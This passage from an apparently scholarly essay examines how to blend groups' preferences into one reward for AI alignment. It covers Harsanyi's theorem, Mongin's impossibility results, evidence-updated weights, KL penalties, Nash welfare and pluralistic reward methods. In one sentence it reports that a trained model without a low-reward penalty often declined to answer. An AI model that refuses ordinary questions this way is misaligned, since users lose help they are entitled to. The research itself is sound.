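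Economists have proved general versions of this result. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) show that a procedure that combines people's probabilities and utilities separately can't always respect unanimous preferences unless one person dictates the outcome. Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, doesn't assume this separation. Everyone, including the planner, has a utility function and a subjective probability for each event, as in Leonard Savage's decision theory. Under weak forms of the Pareto condition and some technical restrictions, the planner's preference must match one person's. Under strong Pareto, no preference for the planner satisfies the conditions.

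The technical restrictions require people's probabilities and utilities to differ enough. Mongin later names two exceptions to the impossibility under strong Pareto. If people have identical probabilities, Harsanyi's theorem applies again. If they have identical utilities, the developer can average the groups' probabilities instead, which gives 0.8(0.85) + 0.2(0.15) = 0.71 in the example. The impossibility is therefore a problem for linear mixing when groups disagree about both facts and values, as a religious community and the general public often do.

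### Whether such agreement should count

The impossibility would matter less if the Pareto condition were too strong, as Mongin argues in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997). Mongin calls unanimity spurious when people share a preference but disagree on the reasons for it, and holds that such unanimity has no normative force. He argues that a planner needs reasons for ranking one option above another, and that people's preference for it is not in itself such a reason, so the planner must look at why they prefer it.

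In the inheritance example, the developer can't accept both groups' reasons. At any single probability q, the base population's expected gain is 2q − 1 and the niche group's is 1 − 2q. These add up to zero, so at least one group is wrong to expect a gain. Both groups can still be rational, and Mongin assumes throughout that people can defend their preferences.

But Mongin's definition of spurious unanimity may be too broad. Both groups prefer C, the answer to the house question that covers both kinds of finance, to an answer the user can't read. The base population likes C because it explains mortgages, and the niche group because it explains the religious objection to interest. These reasons differ, but the developer can accept both. The case against following a shared preference is much stronger when the reasons contradict each other.

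A defender of the Pareto condition might reply that people are entitled to get what they all ask for. Mongin attributes this idea to a different principle, democratic sovereignty, under which a unanimous decision is legitimate because the people made it. For strategic reasons, voters can unanimously elect a president whom some of them consider the worst candidate. That defense could help a developer who put the inheritance proposal to both groups and won their approval, but not one who infers the groups' preferences from annotators' labels, since annotators who compare two answers haven't decided anything on their group's behalf.

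### Keeping λ and blending beliefs separately

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, keep the Pareto condition only for choices that involve identical beliefs. This restores a weighted sum, in which the planner's utility function is a linear combination of individual utilities and the planner's probabilities are a linear combination of individual probabilities.

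A fixed λ remains after this change, but it applies only to values. The developer needs a second number, μ, for the niche group's share in the blended belief. In the example, the blended probability is 0.85 − 0.7μ, so the developer's probability of 0.4 corresponds to μ ≈ 0.64. The niche group then has 20% of the weight on values and 64% of the weight on facts, which is reasonable if the group knows more about how families choose between civil and religious law.

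Ordinary reward models do not separate the two. Annotators who compare responses rely on their own predictions, so a reward model for each group would score the side-by-side answers at +0.7. The sum of the two reward models then differs from the expected mixed utility under any single belief:

| What the developer adds at λ = 0.2 | Probability of the claim | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Each group's own expected utility | 0.85 for base, 0.15 for niche | +0.70 |
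| Utilities, with beliefs blended at μ = 0.2 | 0.71 | +0.25 |
| Utilities, with the developer's belief | 0.40 | −0.12 |

No single probability could produce the first score, because the mixed utility is only +0.6 even if the claim is certainly true. The developer can still defend this score with Harsanyi's theorem by treating each response as a final outcome and ignoring the facts its value depends on. But then the blend includes a gain for each group, even though at most one group can expect to gain on any consistent view of the facts.

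To avoid this, the developer could ask annotators to compare consequences instead of responses, for instance whether they would like more families to choose civil law, and estimate the probabilities of those consequences separately. Pitis suggests a similar approach, recalculating everyone's preferences with one set of probabilities, such as the agent's own. The recalculated preferences may differ from those that people express, so a developer who uses them overrules the groups on matters of fact.

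Other economists keep the Pareto condition and weaken the rationality requirements on the planner. Peitler and Schlag cite work by Yves Sprumont as an example.

### Letting λ follow the evidence

In *Servant of Many Masters*, the computer scientists Critch and Russell (2017) accept agreement that rests on different beliefs and change the weights instead. They consider an agent that acts for two people and receives information along the way. In their example, a robot must divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values the whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's color, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green.

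Splitting the cake gives each of them 20. Suppose the robot instead gives Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green. Each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy. A robot that sees the cake and then maximizes a sum with fixed weights can't match this policy. If Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, the robot always splits the cake. If her weight is below one third, Bob always gets the whole cake, and if it is above two thirds, Alice always gets it. Critch and Russell show that breaking ties by color at the two boundary weights doesn't help.

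They then derive the general rule. Before any evidence arrives, every Pareto-efficient policy maximizes a weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities, each calculated with that party's own beliefs. This sum equals the expected utility in an imaginary problem where a hidden coin, weighted by λ, decides whose beliefs and utilities are the real ones. An agent in that problem would treat each observation as evidence about the coin and update by Bayes' rule. If P_B(o) and P_N(o) are the probabilities that the two groups gave to an observation o, the new mixing weight is

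$$\lambda' = \frac{\lambda\,P_N(o)}{(1-\lambda)\,P_B(o) + \lambda\,P_N(o)}.$$

Suppose the developer starts at λ = 0.2 and runs a trial of the side-by-side inheritance answers. If most readers choose civil law, λ falls to 0.03/0.71, or about 0.04. If most choose religious law, it rises to 0.17/0.29, or about 0.59. Later observations can make the starting value almost irrelevant. If the niche group assigns each of ten successive observations twice the probability that the base population does, λ climbs from 0.2 to 0.996. If both groups assign every observation the same probability, the factors cancel and λ stays fixed. Critch and Russell present this case as Harsanyi's formula.

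The cake example also shows what is wrong with this rule. Alice and Bob's expected payoffs from the bet add up to 54, but the bet always gives 30 to one of them and nothing to the other. Splitting the cake gives them a total of 40. Anyone who weighs Alice and Bob equally and has a single belief about the color, whatever it is, should therefore prefer to split the cake. The rule does well by people's own predictions, but those predictions can't all be right. Mongin calls this kind of agreement spurious.

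The rule also assumes that both parties know each other's beliefs, still disagree, and commit to the policy in advance. Critch and Russell acknowledge that the loser of the implicit bet must be willing to honor the agreement afterward. They have in mind parties such as companies or nations that might otherwise build separate AI systems, and a bet that both sides welcome could make sharing a system more attractive. Such a bet is harder to justify for a religious community whose members never agreed to it. If the community misjudged how readers would respond, it would lose influence over later answers, even on other subjects, although its values and its stake in those answers had not changed.

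### Different attitudes to the future

A fixed λ runs into similar trouble when people agree about the facts but discount the future at different rates. A discount factor of 0.9 means that a benefit one day from now counts for 90% as much as the same benefit today. Pitis gives the example of an agent that chooses each day between work and play. One objective values a day of play at 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5. The other values a day of work at 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two values with equal weights:

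| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | **3.20** |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But the next day, the agent repeats the calculation with the same weights and postpones work again. As a result it always plays, which is the worst plan in the table.

To carry out the original plan, the agent must let the weights change. After one day, the discount factors have reduced the weight on play to 0.5 and the weight on work to 0.9. With these weights, starting work scores 0.9 × 3 = 2.70 and another day of play scores 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the agent starts work. Similarly, suppose the base population's discount factor is 0.5, the niche group's is 0.9, and the developer chooses a plan at λ = 0.2. To follow that plan, the developer must raise λ to about 0.31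 after one period and 0.83 after five, gradually shifting almost all the weight to the more patient niche group.

Pitis proves that the conflict is general. If the parties' discount factors can differ, no blend that gives weight to every party can satisfy all of the expected-utility axioms, Pareto indifference and dynamic consistency. Dynamic consistency requires today's preferences about tomorrow's choices to match tomorrow's preferences. The proof assumes that the blend's rewards depend only on the current situation. Pitis avoids the impossibility by letting rewards also depend on past events, which adds one parameter for each objective. The problem hardly arises for a chatbot that answers isolated questions, but it does arise for an agent that manages a community's money over many years. If the developer holds λ constant, such an agent may keep abandoning its own plans.

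### How training can break unanimity

Even if everyone shares the same beliefs and discount factor, a developer's reward model may still override a unanimous preference. This can't happen if the fitting procedure can give each response any score, because Bradley–Terry fitting then ranks responses by Borda score, which respects unanimity, as Halpern and colleagues explain. But a reward model has to score responses no annotator has seen, so it computes scores from features of the response, and changing one score then changes others.

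Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study the simplest such model. Each response has a list of numerical features, and its reward is a weighted sum of them. They prove that fitting the weights with the Bradley–Terry loss, or with nearly any other convex loss, can rank a response below one that every annotator likes less. This can happen even if the developer has a complete ranking from every annotator and a linear reward could represent each annotator's ranking perfectly. (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, note an incorrect value in the proof, which is easy to correct.)

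The proof uses six responses, but *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that four are enough. In the following four-response example, the two features are how technical and how polite a response is relative to response K. For 60% of annotators, utility is the technical score plus three times the politeness score. The other 40% dislike technical answers and don't care about politeness. Every annotator compares all six pairs and always picks the response they prefer.

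| Response | Technical | Polite | Utility for 60% | Utility for 40% | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 2 | 1 | 5 | −2 | 0.50 |
| H | 1 | 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.31 |
| K | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| K′ | −0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.01 | **−0.001** |

Everyone prefers K′ to K, but the fitted model ranks K higher. Its reward is about 0.187 times the technical score plus 0.128 times the politeness score. G and H differ only in how technical they are, and 60% of annotators prefer G, which raises the technical weight. Ranking K′ above K would require a politeness weight more than twice the technical weight, which would fit the other pairs worse. Since K and K′ have almost the same features, getting their order wrong adds almost nothing to the loss.

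Written as a weighted sum of the two groups' utilities, the fitted reward is 0.043 times the majority's minus 0.144 times the minority's. The minority supplied 40% of the labels, but its utility has a negative weight, which Harsanyi's theorem rules out under the stronger Pareto conditions.

Hollender and Kraiczy compare the cause to a limited budget. When annotators disagree, large reward gaps increase the loss because they make labels favoring the lower-reward response very improbable. Fitting therefore keeps the feature weights small and sets them to suit the comparisons that affect the loss most, which are those with large or common feature differences. The fitted reward can then fail to reflect a unanimous preference between similar responses.

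More flexible reward models don't necessarily help. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail for polynomials of any fixed degree and for small neural networks with one hidden layer and suitably bounded parameters. They build a separate counterexample for each model size, using more responses for larger models, so the result doesn't show how often a large reward model would fail. For linear rewards, they show that unanimity holds under suitable assumptions if the feature differences between compared responses are all the same size and point equally often in every direction. Developers can't meet this condition exactly, but they can get closer to it by choosing or reweighting comparisons.

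Another remedy is to replace the fitting rule. Ge and colleagues rank responses from the top down. For each place, they consider only the responses that a linear reward can put there without reversing a unanimous preference, and choose the one that wins the most majority contests. Their rule respects unanimity by design, but it uses only the direction of majority preferences, not their strength, so it doesn't produce a Harsanyi sum.

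Nasipuri and colleagues measured how often fitted rewards violate unanimity, using data from the Habermas Machine, a system that drafts statements to help groups find common ground. They sampled 500 elections, in each of which five people had ranked four AI-written statements on a topic, and fitted linear rewards to features from a standard text-embedding model. Bradley–Terry fitting reversed 2.24% of the unanimous preferences and 22.7% of the other majority preferences. Their own method, which directly penalizes reversed comparisons, reduced these figures to 0.44% and 1.7%. The rates for deployed reward models could be quite different, because developers often train a reward model's features along with its weights, whereas the features in this study were fixed.

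Keeping the two groups' labels separate would prevent the reversal in the four-response example. Everyone within each group has the same ranking, so the fit can increase the reward gaps until every pair is in the right order. But a group's reward model can reverse a preference that all its members share if they disagree about other pairs. The sum of two reward models therefore satisfies the Pareto condition for the models' scores, but not necessarily for the preferences of the people who supplied the labels.

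## Whether the blend must follow expected utility

Respecting every shared preference does not guarantee that a developer's blend is a weighted sum, so Premise 2 of the argument also requires the blended preference to satisfy the expected-utility axioms. Independence is the axiom that matters most here. Kurata and Nakamura and others show that the weighted-sum result holds even without completeness. Without independence, the Pareto condition also permits a blend that takes the product of the two utilities, or the smaller of them.

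### Diamond's objection and the replies

The economist Peter Diamond challenged this premise in 1967. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, illustrate his objection with a donated kidney. Two patients, Ann and Bob, need it equally, would benefit equally and have waited equally long, so it would be just as good for Ann to get it as for Bob. Many people still think tossing a coin is better than giving the kidney to either patient outright, because the one who goes without will at least have had a fair chance.

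Independence rules out this preference. If two outcomes are equally good, they must remain equally good when each is mixed, half and half, with "Ann gets the kidney". Bob's outcome then becomes the coin toss, while Ann's remains a certain kidney for Ann, so the toss can't be better than giving Ann the kidney. The objection doesn't affect the other premises, since Ann and Bob may both maximize expected utility, and a planner who tosses the coin overrides no preference they share.

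In *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics*, Harsanyi (1978) counted the sure-thing principle, a close relative of independence, among the "absolutely compelling rationality requirements for serious policy decisions". Under this principle, a planner compares two options only in the events where their results differ. If the coin would land heads, Ann gets the kidney with or without the toss. If it would land tails, the toss gives the kidney to Bob instead of Ann, but their claims are equal, so the toss adds nothing. Harsanyi also argued that anyone who finds a sum too indifferent to inequality should give up the axiom that ties social preferences to individual ones, rather than the rationality axioms. He thought this would often mean putting equality ahead of humanitarian concerns.

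A planner who sides with Diamond also has trouble acting on the result of a coin toss. Suppose the coin favors Bob. Giving Bob the kidney is now a sure outcome, which is worse than another toss by the planner's own standard. The planner can stop tossing only by taking into account the toss that has already taken place.

The philosopher John Broome suggests including such facts in the description of the outcomes. "Ann gets the kidney after a fair draw" can then be a better outcome than "Ann gets the kidney because the doctor chose her", and a planner can prefer the toss without breaking any axiom. Bradley and Stefánsson see some truth in this but question whether anyone can redescribe the outcomes without contradiction. One difficulty is that Harsanyi's theorem uses lotteries over all outcomes, including lotteries that guarantee a single outcome. Nobody can guarantee Ann "the kidney after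 a fair draw", since a draw with a guaranteed result isn't fair.

Broome's reply is also hard to implement in training. The reward model would have to give the same response a higher score if it came from a policy that might have answered differently. Standard reward models score a response to a prompt without receiving the probabilities the policy gave to other responses.

People's attitudes to risk may matter too. Bradley and Stefánsson show that if a planner respects unanimous preferences and Ann and Bob have the same attitude to risk, the toss is better exactly when the planner dislikes inequality more than they dislike risk. In one of their examples, the patients are so averse to risk that each values a half chance of the kidney at only a quarter of the kidney. The two half chances are then worth half a kidney in total, so a planner who adds these values would rather give the whole kidney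 to one patient outright. A developer can't tell from ordinary labels which case applies.

### One shared answer

Suppose the model writes a single answer to the house question for a public web page that both groups read. It can give only A (ordinary mortgages) or B (interest-free finance). The base population gets utility 1 from A and 0 from B, the niche group gets the reverse, and λ is 0.2. If the model gives A with probability p, the base population's expected utility is p and the niche group's is 1 − p.

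Linear mixing scores this policy at 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1, so the page always shows A. Weighted Nash welfare, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies the utilities instead of adding them and uses the weights as exponents:

$$p^{0.8}\,(1-p)^{0.2}.$$

Taking logarithms and setting the derivative to zero gives 0.8/p = 0.2/(1 − p), so p = 0.8. A max–min rule makes the worse-off group as well off as possible, so p = 0.5.

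| Rule | Probability of A | Base population's expected utility | Niche group's expected utility | Satisfies independence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear mixing | 100% | 1.0 | 0.0 | Yes |
| Weighted Nash welfare | 80% | 0.8 | 0.2 | No |
| Max–min | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| Linear mixing with a KL penalty (β ≈ 0.43, uniform reference model) | 80% | 0.8 | 0.2 | No |

All of these policies are Pareto-efficient, so each maximizes some weighted sum, in this case the one with λ = 0.5. Nash welfare violates independence in the same way Diamond's planner does. It assigns 0 to choosing A for certain and 0 to choosing B for certain, but 0.61 to the 80–20 lottery between them.

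Broome's theory of fairness offers a reason to choose 80–20. According to *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents’ Claims* (2016), Broome holds that when several people have claims to one indivisible good, each person's chance of getting it should be proportional to the strength of their claim. James Kirkpatrick and Nick Eastwood object that weighted lotteries are unacceptable. A developer who sides with Broome must also read λ as the strength of the niche group's claim to get its way, whereas in a sum λ sets how much a gain for one group counts against a loss for the other. These can differ because a group could have a strong claim without much at stake.

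Nash welfare can favor a compromise over randomizing between extremes. Suppose the model can also give C, an answer that covers both kinds of finance and is worth 0.7 to the base population and 0.6 to the niche group. Under weighted Nash welfare, the model gives C two thirds of the time and A one third. The base population still gets 0.8, but the niche group gets 0.4 instead of 0.2. Linear mixing at λ = 0.2 still always selects A.

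Another advantage of Nash welfare is that it needs no common unit. Tripling U_N multiplies every product by the same number and leaves the best policy unchanged. It does need a zero point. Suppose having no answer is worth 0 to the niche group, A is worth 0.1, and B is worth 1.1. The best policy then shows A 88% of the time. If A is worth 0.25 and B 1.25, the best policy always shows A. The group's preferences between A and B are the same in both cases, but it has less influence in the second because it counts as better off to begin with.

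### What the KL penalty does to independence

Most developers who train on a sum still get a policy that randomizes, because of the KL penalty. If the reference model gives A and B equally often, the trained policy's log-odds of A are (0.8 − 0.2)/β. To give A 80% of the time, the policy needs log-odds of ln 4, or about 1.39, so β must be 0.6/1.39 ≈ 0.43.

The KL penalty makes the training objective itself violate independence. Expected reward is linear in the policy's probabilities, but KL divergence is convex, so a mixture of two different policies has a smaller penalty than the two policies have on average. At λ = 0.5, A and B both have a mixed score of 0.5. A policy that always gives A has a divergence of ln 2 from the reference model, so its penalty is 0.30 and its net score is 0.20. A policy that always gives B also scores 0.20. A coin flip between A and B matches the reference model,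 so it has no penalty and scores 0.50. The objective therefore ranks the coin flip above both sure answers, as in Diamond's example.

The objective can also violate the Pareto condition. Suppose both groups rate a corrected version of an answer 0.1 higher than the original, and the reference model gives the original 90% of the time. Always giving the corrected version adds 0.1 in reward but incurs a penalty of about 1.0 at β = 0.43. Keeping the reference model unchanged adds 0.01 with no penalty, so the objective ranks it higher, although both groups would prefer always getting the corrected version. The trained policy gives the corrected version 12% of the time.

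A defender of linear mixing can reply that the premise concerns only the score, and that the penalty isn't part of the blended preference. Developers add the penalty as a precaution, because reward models become unreliable on responses unlike those in their training data. This is a fair reply, but it means that Harsanyi's theorem can justify only the score, not the policy that users interact with.

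The penalty also doesn't produce a fair lottery, except by coincidence. The result depends on the scale of the utilities as well as the reference model. With β still at 0.43 and a uniform reference model, tripling both groups' utilities raises the share of A to 98.5%. At λ = 0.01 with the original utilities, the niche group still gets its answer 9% of the time, compared with 1% under weighted Nash welfare. A developer who wants the niche group's probability of getting its answer to reflect its claim has to build that into the rule.

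### When no blend is needed

The conflict between A and B arises because both groups read the same page. Now suppose that users ask in private and the model knows which group each user belongs to. For simplicity, let the niche group lie outside the base population. An outcome is then a pair (a, b), where a is the answer that base users receive and b is the answer that niche users receive. If people care only about the answers their own group receives, the mixed score is

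$$(1-\lambda)\,U_B(a) + \lambda\,U_N(b).$$

The developer can maximize each term separately. For every λ strictly between 0 and 1, the best pair is A for base users and B for niche users, which gives each group a utility of 1. Nash welfare and max–min lead to the same pair. The developer therefore doesn't need to justify a λ or find a common scale, and the dispute about independence doesn't affect the choice.

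This is steerable pluralism, one of the three kinds Sorensen and colleagues define. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* describes one way to provide it. The developer keeps several policies, and for each prompt the system uses the one that best matches the user's declared preference. The paper recommends this for personal assistants and for safety policies that differ between groups.

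It may be unclear which group a user belongs to. If the user has a probability q of belonging to the niche group, A has an expected utility of 1 − q for that user and B has an expected utility of q. Choosing the response with the higher expected utility resembles linear mixing with λ = q, but λ is a judgment about how much each group should count, while q is a matter of fact that the developer can check against data or the model can settle by asking the user.

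Blending becomes necessary again when an answer affects people other than its reader. For example, advice about inheritance can affect a niche user's relatives, who may not belong to the group. Suppose that explaining only the religious rules to niche users raises their utility by 1 and lowers the base population's utility by 0.3. At λ = 0.2, the mixed score changes by 0.2 − 0.24 = −0.04, so the developer should not do it. The change becomes positive when λ exceeds about 0.23.

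There are also reasons to give everyone the same answer even when the model can tell users apart. Shirali and colleagues mention cases where a widely accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than individual tastes. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* warns that extreme personalization can reinforce people's biases and create echo chambers, and gives this as one reason for using only a few policies.

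### Nonlinear rules for training

When a single policy has to serve both groups, a developer who rejects a sum of utilities must also reject one of the premises behind it. Mongin and Pivato (2018) distinguish between judging options ex ante, before the uncertainty is resolved, and ex post, after it is resolved. The ex ante criterion respects unanimous preferences between risky options. The ex post criterion respects unanimous preferences between final results and adds a theory of rational choice for society. A planner can satisfy both when the probabilities are given, and under Harsanyi's premises this leads to a sum. Nash welfare and max–min, applied to expected utilities, keep the ex ante criterion but give up independence. A developer can instead transform each response's utilities and then maximize the expected total, which keeps independence but gives up the ex ante criterion.

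Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, show how to train for Nash welfare, max–min or a sum when the developer knows which party supplied each label. They fit a separate reward function for each party but assume that all the functions depend on a small set of shared features, so that parties with little data can benefit from others' labels. They then choose a policy cautiously, allowing for uncertainty in each party's estimated rewards. They prove bounds on how far this policy can fall short of the best one, provided that the data cover the relevant responses well enough and annotators answer honestly. The developer must still supply the parties' weights.

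Zhong and colleagues motivate their method with three responses, P, M and Q. Half of the population gives P a reward of 1, M a reward of 1/2 and Q a reward of 0, and the other half has the opposite rewards for P and Q. Pooled labels can't separate the responses, but they point out that Nash welfare or max–min, applied to the two halves' separate rewards, selects M. However, a coin flip between P and Q also gives each half an expected reward of 1/2. A rule based only on expected rewards can't distinguish this coin flip from M, so a developer who prefers M must care about equal results as well as equal chances.

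Transforming the rewards can express that concern. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, exaggerate low rewards and dampen high ones before adding them. In the version they found best, a reward r becomes

$$f(r) = \begin{cases} \ln(r-\tau+1) & \text{if } r > \tau,\\ k\,(r-\tau) & \text{if } r \le \tau, \end{cases}$$

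where τ is the lowest satisfactory reward and k sets the penalty for falling below it. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model for helpfulness and harmlessness and transformed only the harmlessness reward, with τ = 0 and k = 2. A larger Gemma model compared the results with those of a plain sum. Leaving out ties, it preferred the new model 75% of the time for harmlessness and 52% of the time for helpfulness. The extra penalty on low rewards mattered most. Without it, the model often avoided answering, and its helpfulness fell sharply.

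That experiment balanced two qualities of a response, but a developer could apply the same formula to the two groups' utilities, U_B and U_N. For the house question, with τ = 0.5, k = 2 and λ = 0.2, C scores 0.165 and A scores 0.124, so the compromise now beats the base population's favorite. But the formula conflicts with the Pareto condition, as in the earlier refusal example. Both groups prefer a coin flip between A and B to a vague answer worth 0.45 to each, yet the coin flip scores −0.30 and the vague answer scores −0.10. Like other purely ex post rules, the formula also never ranks a lottery above both of the sure outcomes it mixes, so it can't favor the lottery in Diamond's kidney example.

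Kim and colleagues don't use utilities. Their benchmark, described earlier, ties a response's probability to the share of people who like it best. Their method for meeting it gives each response y a probability proportional to u(y), the lowest share of choices that y wins against any rival. Anyone whose favorite is y prefers it to every rival, so the share of people who like y best can't exceed u(y).

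Suppose niche annotators make up 20% of the total and rank the answers B, C, A, while the base population ranks them A, C, B. Then u is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for each of B and C. These sum to 1.2, so the model gives A 67% of the time and B and C 17% each. Each response's probability is at least 1/1.2, or 83%, of the share of annotators who rank it first. With the utilities used so far, this policy gives the base population an expected utility of 0.78 and the niche group 0.27. The weighted Nash policy gives them 0.80 and 0.40, so both groups would prefer it, but a method that ignores strength of preference can't detect this improvement.

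Kim and colleagues tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. On average, the film that did worst by this standard still got 49% of its fans' share, whereas standard fine-tuning gave some people's favorites no chance. But the method's picks were less popular, winning 60% of comparisons with a random film, against 78% for standard fine-tuning. The researchers prove that some such conflict is unavoidable, because no rule can both guarantee every group a share and always choose a response that beats all others by majority vote. When they fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on data from groups with different tastes in style, the corresponding lowest fraction rose from 0.38 under direct preference optimization to 0.50, while the share of comparisons won against the original model fell only from 85% to 84%.

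*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* uses a set of reward functions instead of one. The share of functions that rank one response above another should match the share of annotators who do. If 80% of annotators prefer A to B, any single function has a squared error of at least 0.04 on that pair, while five equally weighted functions, four of which rank A higher, have none. Finding a perfectly matched set is generally computationally intractable, but a set of size on the order of 1/ε can always achieve an average error of at most ε. In the paper's experiments, the trained sets had a lower error than the best possible single function. The developer can train one policy per function and pick a policy at random for each query.

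The paper also proves that a developer can remove extreme reward functions without losing much accuracy, but this is risky for a niche group. A function counts as extreme if its rate of disagreement with a random annotator exceeds some multiple of the lowest rate that any function could achieve. Suppose the niche group supplies 20% of the annotators, and the members of each group all agree with one another. Where the groups differ, the base population's function disagrees with 20% of annotators and the niche group's with 80%. The niche group's rate is therefore four times the lowest rate, however rarely the groups differ, so a cutoff at three times would delete its function.

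### An argument for sums from the data

Shirali and colleagues defend adding rewards without relying on independence or lotteries. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people's choices depend only on differences between rewards, so pairwise labels don't fully reveal a group's rewards. For example, adding 2 to all of the niche group's rewards changes no label, and Shirali and colleagues think it shouldn't change how the blend ranks responses either. According to their Proposition 3.1, if a blend ranks responses the same way for every set of rewards that fits the data, then under weak technical conditions it must be affine (a weighted sum of the rewards plus a constant).

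Max–min fails this test. Among A, B and C, it chooses C, which gives the worse-off group 0.6. Adding 2 to the niche group's rewards makes A worth 1 to the base population and 2 to the niche group, so its lower value is 1, while C's is 0.7. Max–min then switches to A, even though the annotators made the same choices. Linear mixing keeps its ranking because the mixed score of every response rises by 2λ. Like max–min, Nash welfare fails because it depends on a zero point.

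The proof is short. Let f be the blending rule, r the list of the groups' rewards for a response, and c a list of constants, one per group. Shirali and colleagues reason that the difference f(r₂ + c) − f(r₁ + c) can't depend on c. Setting r₁ to zero and writing g(r) for f(r) − f(0), this gives

$$g(r + c) = g(r) + g(c).$$

If f is continuous or increasing, only linear functions satisfy this equation, so f is affine.

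One step requires that adding constants preserve the differences between a rule's values, but the proposition assumes only that it preserves their ranking. The exponential of a sum keeps the ranking but not the differences, because adding constants to the terms multiplies all its values by the same factor. The step is valid if the trained policy must also stay the same, since with a KL penalty the policy depends on the size of the differences. Shirali and colleagues describe the goal this way elsewhere in the paper. The missing assumption doesn't matter for choosing a single best response, because the exponential of a sum ranks responses exactly as the sum does.

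More seriously, the proposition covers only rules that score a response from the groups' rewards for that response alone. Borda scores fall outside it, as Shirali and colleagues note, because they also depend on the alternatives. Max–min can fall outside it for the same reason if the developer measures each group's gain from its least favorite response, since adding a constant to a group's rewards then makes no difference. But suppose the model could also give an answer that insults the niche group, worth −5 to it and 0 to the base population. The niche group's measured gain from A rises from 0 to 5, so max–min switches from the compromise, C, to A, and the niche group is worse off merely because the insult was possible.

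It is safer to choose a fixed zero point and collect the data for it. If annotators compare responses with a refusal, and the developer treats a refusal as equally bad for both groups, then max–min and Nash welfare give answers that don't depend on arbitrary constants. Proposition 3.1 is therefore a reason to add rewards when a developer has only ordinary comparisons, but it doesn't show that a fair blend has to be a sum.

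Adding rewards also requires additional data. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can reliably learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous labels. If everyone's rewards are multiplied by 100, and people who are indifferent between all responses are then added until they make up 99% of the population, the average reward stays the same but almost all labels become coin flips. Continuing in this way makes the data for any two rankings look alike. Shirali and colleagues recommend fitting a separate reward model for each type of user and averaging the results, which is the method of adding rewards described earlier. The proposition itself permits any λ, but they regard equal weight per person as the natural choice. They think other weights need a strong justification, though they accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more.

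It also assumes that everyone's choices follow the same formula with the same amount of noise, so that the developer can infer the size of a reward difference from how often people choose each response. If the niche group's annotators might be more careful or more careless than others, the labels don't determine the scale of their rewards. Tripling U_N is then as consistent with the data as adding a constant to it, and at λ = 0.2 the tripling changes the winner from A to C. Linear mixing therefore fails the test that ruled out max–min. The ranking under weighted Nash welfare survives a change of scale but not a change of zero point. The only continuous rules whose rankings survive both changes are those that follow one group and ignore the other, or that treat all responses as equal.

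## Comparing strength of preference between people

Tripling a group's utilities leaves its preferences unchanged but can change which response has the highest weighted sum. A developer who adds utilities therefore needs a justified common scale, which is premise 5 of the argument. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves separates two problems in justifying such a scale. The developer has to measure how much more a person gains from one outcome than from another, and then compare that gain with somebody else's.

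### What the utilities measure

Harsanyi thought the theorem supports utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being. Amartya Sen disagreed. The utilities in the theorem are numbers that represent a person's choices between lotteries, and the axioms don't make them measure how well that person's life goes. *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) quotes Sen's complaint that the theorem contains "no independent concept of individual utilities" for social welfare to be the sum of.

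In the house question, the niche group gives C, the answer that covers both kinds of finance, a utility of 0.6. This means its members are indifferent between C and a lottery with a 60% chance of B (interest-free finance only) and a 40% chance of D (an unreadable answer). It doesn't follow that C gives them 60% of the benefit of B. Perhaps C gives them only 36% of it, and they settle for C because they dislike risk. Suppose also that the base population's utilities do match its well-being. At λ = 0.4 the two scales then favor different responses:

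| Response | Weighted sum of utilities | Weighted sum of well-being |
|---|---|---|
| A: ordinary mortgages | 0.60 | **0.60** |
| B: interest-free only | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| C: both, explained | **0.66** | 0.56 |

The economist John Weymark developed Sen's objection in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (2012), a chapter first published in 1991. He adds that the linear form of the result depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers. If the niche group's well-being w is the square of its lottery utility, the same blend can be written as (1−λ)U_B + λ√w, which ranks the responses exactly as before but is no longer linear in w.

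A developer who only wants to combine preferences can accept both points and continue, because the theorem still describes how the blended preference ranks lotteries. The objection matters once the developer defends λ by saying that equal benefits to the two groups should count in a certain proportion, since that defense requires a measure of benefit.

### Whether lotteries can measure well-being

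Harsanyi replied that someone who gives up a safe answer for a small chance of a better one does so because the better one matters much more to them. A developer who relies on this reply has to ask annotators about lotteries, which ordinary labels don't cover. The developer must also assume that the two groups' choices differ because of what they care about, not because one group dislikes risk more.

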